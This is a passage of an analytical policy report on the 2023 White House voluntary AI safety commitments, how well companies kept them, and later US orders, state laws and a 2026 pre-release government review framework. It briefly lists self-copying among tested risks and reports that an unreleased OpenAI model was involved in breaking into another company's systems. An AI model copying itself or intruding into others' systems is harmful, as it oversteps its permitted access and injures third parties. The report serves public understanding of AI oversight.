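The FTC still claims this power. It later warned AI companies to honor commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. Under the Trump administration, the FTC (2025) sued Air AI over allegedly false promises of earnings and refunds. In July 2026, it proposed a policy stating that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

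The FTC has also become more reluctant to restrict AI developers. Holland & Knight (2026) described how it canceled an earlier order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. That case was about what users might do with a tool, so it is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a company that broke its promises. The FTC does not appear to have brought any case based on the July commitments.

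### A first step, or what the companies already did?

Many critics said the companies had promised very little new. Experts told the New York Times that the commitments matched what the companies were already doing, and its reporters called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator". The reporters pointed out that a company would want to protect its model weights anyway, since they are valuable property. Seamans, an economist at New York University, also thought the companies were probably doing some of these things already.

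Others objected to how the White House had reached the agreement. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) that a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" was not enough. She argued that a public deliberation would raise issues that threatened the companies' business models. The companies promised nothing about the copyrighted work they trained on, competition, or the resources their models consumed, and these omissions support her argument. Jim Steyer, who had met Biden in San Francisco a month before, doubted that the companies would keep even the promises they had made. Judging by history, he said, many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk", in a statement quoted by O'Brien and Miller (2023) in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google,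 Meta, Microsoft*.

Suleyman defended the agreement from the companies' side, telling the Associated Press that letting testers try to break a model and then sharing their methods with competitors was "a pretty significant commitment", and that the companies would not otherwise have come together. But on Twitter he called it a "small but positive first step", according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the AI Bill of Rights, said that voluntary efforts help organizations learn how to set themselves up to govern AI. Rob Reich, another of Biden's guests in June, called the agreement "a big step forward" in a tweet quoted by Common Dreams (2023). In the same article, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called it a "modest, but necessary, step".

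Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, made the fullest case for the promises. She wrote that companies that test their models and report the results create records the FTC can use. She also thought voluntary disclosure might work better than a law, because American courts can strike down a requirement to publish information as compelled speech, as one did with a Maryland law on political advertisements. But she wrongly wrote that the companies had promised tools to give researchers access to data and models. The tools they promised are for checking whether a company's system made a particular picture or recording. Six days earlier, Tech Brew (2023) had reported that Nonnecke and the linguist Emily Bender did not expect much from the commitments and put more hope in the FTC.

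The critics were right about much of the content, though a promise to continue a good practice can still be useful. Competition gives companies a reason to cut testing short, and a public commitment makes doing so more embarrassing. But that depends on someone noticing, and nobody was responsible for checking. The promise to share information is the most likely to have changed something. Five days after the speech, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety together, although Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not founders.

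Biden was right to call the promises "real", since the companies had made them publicly and in writing. He also called them "concrete", which fits the rewards for finding faults but not the research commitment or the pledge to help with society's greatest challenges.

Even with the agreement, Biden said, managing the risk "is going to require some new laws, regulations, and oversight". Zients said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that the government needed legislation to hire experts and to get the authority to hold companies accountable. Many of the agreement's supporters wanted the same. Paul Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the agreement "must lead towards future binding regulations".

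Axios warned that the companies' promises could give Congress an excuse to delay stricter rules. Members had recently proposed several, including a bill on AI and biological weapons, but Biden endorsed none of them in his speech. The only legislation he described was the privacy law he had already requested because of social media, and it would not have made any of the eight promises binding.

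## Whether the promises were kept and whether law followed

Nine more companies made the commitments after Biden's speech. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, kept the eight promises but changed their scope. The promises about particular models now applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, whereas in July 2023 they had applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best. A company that lagged behind its rivals would therefore have to provide outside testing and a public report for its next big model under the September wording, but not under the July wording. It is unclear whether the new scope also applied to the first seven companies.

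### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on all 16 companies. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company stores weights securely, has a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it did what the indicator described; leaks and press reports did not count.

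Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. That level of agreement is decent but not close, since two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

The average score was 53.3%. The July seven averaged 69.0% and the September eight 44.6%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, got 13.3%. The July companies scored as follows, overall and on three of the eight commitments:

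| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Protecting weights | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 76.7% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 33% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| Inflection | 36.7% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% | 35% | 23% | 64% |

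The red-teaming column matters most for judging Biden's speech, because he had equated safety with testing before release. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the White House's list. Microsoft and Amazon documented tests by their own staff but received no point for using outside testers. All 16 companies publicly reported what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five published safety evaluations.

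Watermarking and provenance had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because some companies had nothing to watermark. Anthropic, for example, got full marks although Claude did not generate images. The eight companies that did build image or audio models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The lowest average score was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another because they treat Palantir inconsistently. They list it among eleven companies that scored zero, but their score table gives it all three points, which leaves ten zeros. The average is 22.9% with those points and 17% without them. The overall mean of 53.3% includes them, so 22.9% fits the rest of the paper. Either way, Meta and Inflection are the only companies that signed in July and scored zero.

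There was also little evidence that the companies had kept their promise to share information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for that promise, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly.

### How far to trust the scores

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company can keep a promise without publishing proof. Only the commitment on public reports required publication. A company may be sensible not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights, since that would help a thief, but it has less excuse for not disclosing its work on cancer or climate change.

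The researchers also scored each company's leading model, even if it was not more powerful than the rest of the industry's, so some of the zeros may be for models that the July wording did not cover. Other scoring was generous. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

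The scores cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, or any company that never signed. They found that early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum did better, but the two groups were nearly identical. The Forum's six members at the time were the seven companies that signed in July 2023, minus Inflection, which had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. The researchers suspect that the early signatories did better because their business practices fitted the commitments better. Critics made a similar point in 2023, when they said the companies were promising what they already did.

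An earlier check gave similar results on which promises were easiest to keep. A year after the speech, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven companies that had made promises in July 2023 what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who find faults and reporting publicly.

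### Late reports and a deleted pledge

Public reporting is the promise outsiders can check most easily, and in 2025 two of the study's best performers released models without safety reports. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March, describing the release as experimental, and published a safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and told TechCrunch it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

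Neither company clearly broke its commitment. The commitment sets no deadline for a report, so Google could publish late without violating it, but people used one of the world's strongest models for weeks before they could read its safety test results. OpenAI's defense depends on what "current" means in the July text, which is unclear. If it meant current as of July 2023, OpenAI owed a report because GPT-4.1 was more powerful than GPT-4, but if it meant current at GPT-4.1's release, OpenAI probably did not, because better models were already on sale.

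Voluntary promises also don't cover companies that never make them. Elon Musk's xAI, which signed neither version of the White House commitments, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and didn't publish a safety report until the following month.

By early March 2025, about six weeks after Biden left office, Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, noticed the change. Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

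In July 2026 Anthropic updated the page on its voluntary commitments. It described red-teaming by staff and outsiders, a report with each new family of models, rewards for people who find flaws, and controls that require two people to approve access to its models. These practices cover much of what it promised Biden. But Anthropic labels each practice with the pledges it relates to, and those labels include the G7's code of conduct, the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and several others, but not the July 2023 commitments. The omission suggests that newer pledges have overtaken the 2023 commitments, but it is only weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped them.

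### The executive order

In his July speech, Biden said he would take executive action in the weeks ahead, work with both parties on legislation, and work with allies on a common international framework.

Biden took the executive action fourteen weeks later, signing Executive Order 14110. Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies, but it also imposed duties on companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Developers of the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the models did in red-team tests. This applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any public model was known to have used in 2023, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very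 large computing clusters had to report them too. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

These duties filled a gap in the July commitments, which had let companies keep their most dangerous findings to themselves. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* also called, in its first principle, for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", which the July text had lacked. But no company had to pass a test before releasing a model, so even Biden's strongest policy did not make his demand for safety before release a legal duty.

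Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes what he canceled as a mandatory version of the review he later set up. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody canceled the voluntary commitments. Biden had presented them as a stopgap until there was law, and they outlasted the only binding rules he made for developers.

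### Congress and the states

Congress had still not passed a general AI law by early December 2026, but it had legislated on narrower problems. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, for example, made it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including pictures made with AI.

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, led the Senate's main effort on AI legislation in 2023 and organized private meetings with company heads and experts. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls the secrecy "a consequential mistake". Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to it in a letter to Schumer in June 2023. Open hearings might have produced a better bill, but secrecy is unlikely to be the whole reason that none passed, because later attempts also ran into trouble. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by September 2026 (Everett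 and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

One obstacle to a federal law is its effect on state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. New York has passed its RAISE Act, and Illinois legislators took up SB 315. In December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), Trump directed his advisers to work with Congress on a single federal framework that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticized as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI suggested a compromise in which Congress would copy the state laws into federal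 law and then stop the states from adding more, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism."

The July commitments were to last until similar regulations took effect, and the text does not specify federal ones, so state laws might count. A company could argue that California law has now replaced its promise to publish reports, though hardly its promises on watermarks or research. Anthropic keeps one document for complying with SB 53 and similar rules and another for what it does voluntarily.

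The November 2026 election improved the chances of a federal law. Democrats won both chambers, and Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for Senate leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both senators that "the U.S. Senate is acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI. But Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and most bills need some Republican votes in the Senate.

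### International rules

The international framework Biden forecast consisted mainly of more voluntary promises. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers in October 2023. Days later, at a summit in Britain, 29 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, promising to study AI risks together. In May 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments, and the new signatories included xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.

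The European Union passed a binding AI law in 2024, but it acted independently and had begun work on the law long before Biden spoke. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States under Trump declined to sign the joint declaration.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that returned to testing before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners". The public could wait longer because the partners get the model first, although news reports often describe the period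 as 30 days before public release.

Companies influenced the terms. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. According to Just Security, Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand over worries that the draft would slow American companies in their race with China.

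| | July 2023 commitments | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises what | Companies promise to test, report and protect their models | Companies may offer the government access, and the government promises confidentiality |
| Main risks | Weapons, hacking, self-copying, bias and others | Hacking |
| Who tests | The company, with some outside experts | The government |
| When | For each major public release, with no set period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
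| Who learns the results | The public, except for findings too dangerous to publish | The government, which may share them with developers and researchers |
| What follows a refusal | No penalty, though the FTC might act on a broken promise | No penalty, and an explicit statement that the order authorizes no mandatory licensing |

The new arrangement improves on the old one's weakest point, because someone other than the company does the testing. But it is much narrower and does not cover discrimination, fraud or privacy.

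Company representatives discussed the finished framework at the White House on 4 August. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, they came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, five of the seven that made the July 2023 commitments. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework seems to leave out models with public weights, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. It may also limit how much a company's own staff can use a model during the review. The July 2023 commitments had no such limit, since their testing promise concerned public releases. This weakness was visible by August 2026, because an unreleased OpenAI model had been involved in breaking into another company's systems.

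### Is it a license?

Trump's order sets no penalty for companies that refuse review. But ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. They returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

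Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system, though none of them is one by itself. He made his full case in August in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and used the label in the title of an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). He reasons that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. He adds that Biden's order, which Trump had revoked for hindering innovation, placed much smaller burdens on companies. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the other side of politics, had reached the same conclusion.

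Another article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require licenses without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Conner also thinks Congress never gave Trump that power, but he argues that companies obey anyway, because a company that wants to sell its model now gains little from winning in court next year.

The Anthropic case is weaker evidence than Conner suggests. The framework did not exist until August, so the government cannot have punished Anthropic in June for refusing to join it. The administration was already in a separate legal fight with the company, and Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The case does show that the government can take a model off the market under a different law, which gives companies a good reason to cooperate. The GPT-5.6 launch fits the word "licensing" better,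 because OpenAI held back a finished product until officials agreed. The clearest test would be a company releasing a covered model without offering it for review, but no such case seems to be public.

If this is licensing, it lacks the usual protections, such as published conditions and a right of appeal. Wang and colleagues could score companies against the exact wording of the July commitments because the text was public, but nobody outside the process could do the same with the 2026 framework, which the administration has kept secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models the framework covers.
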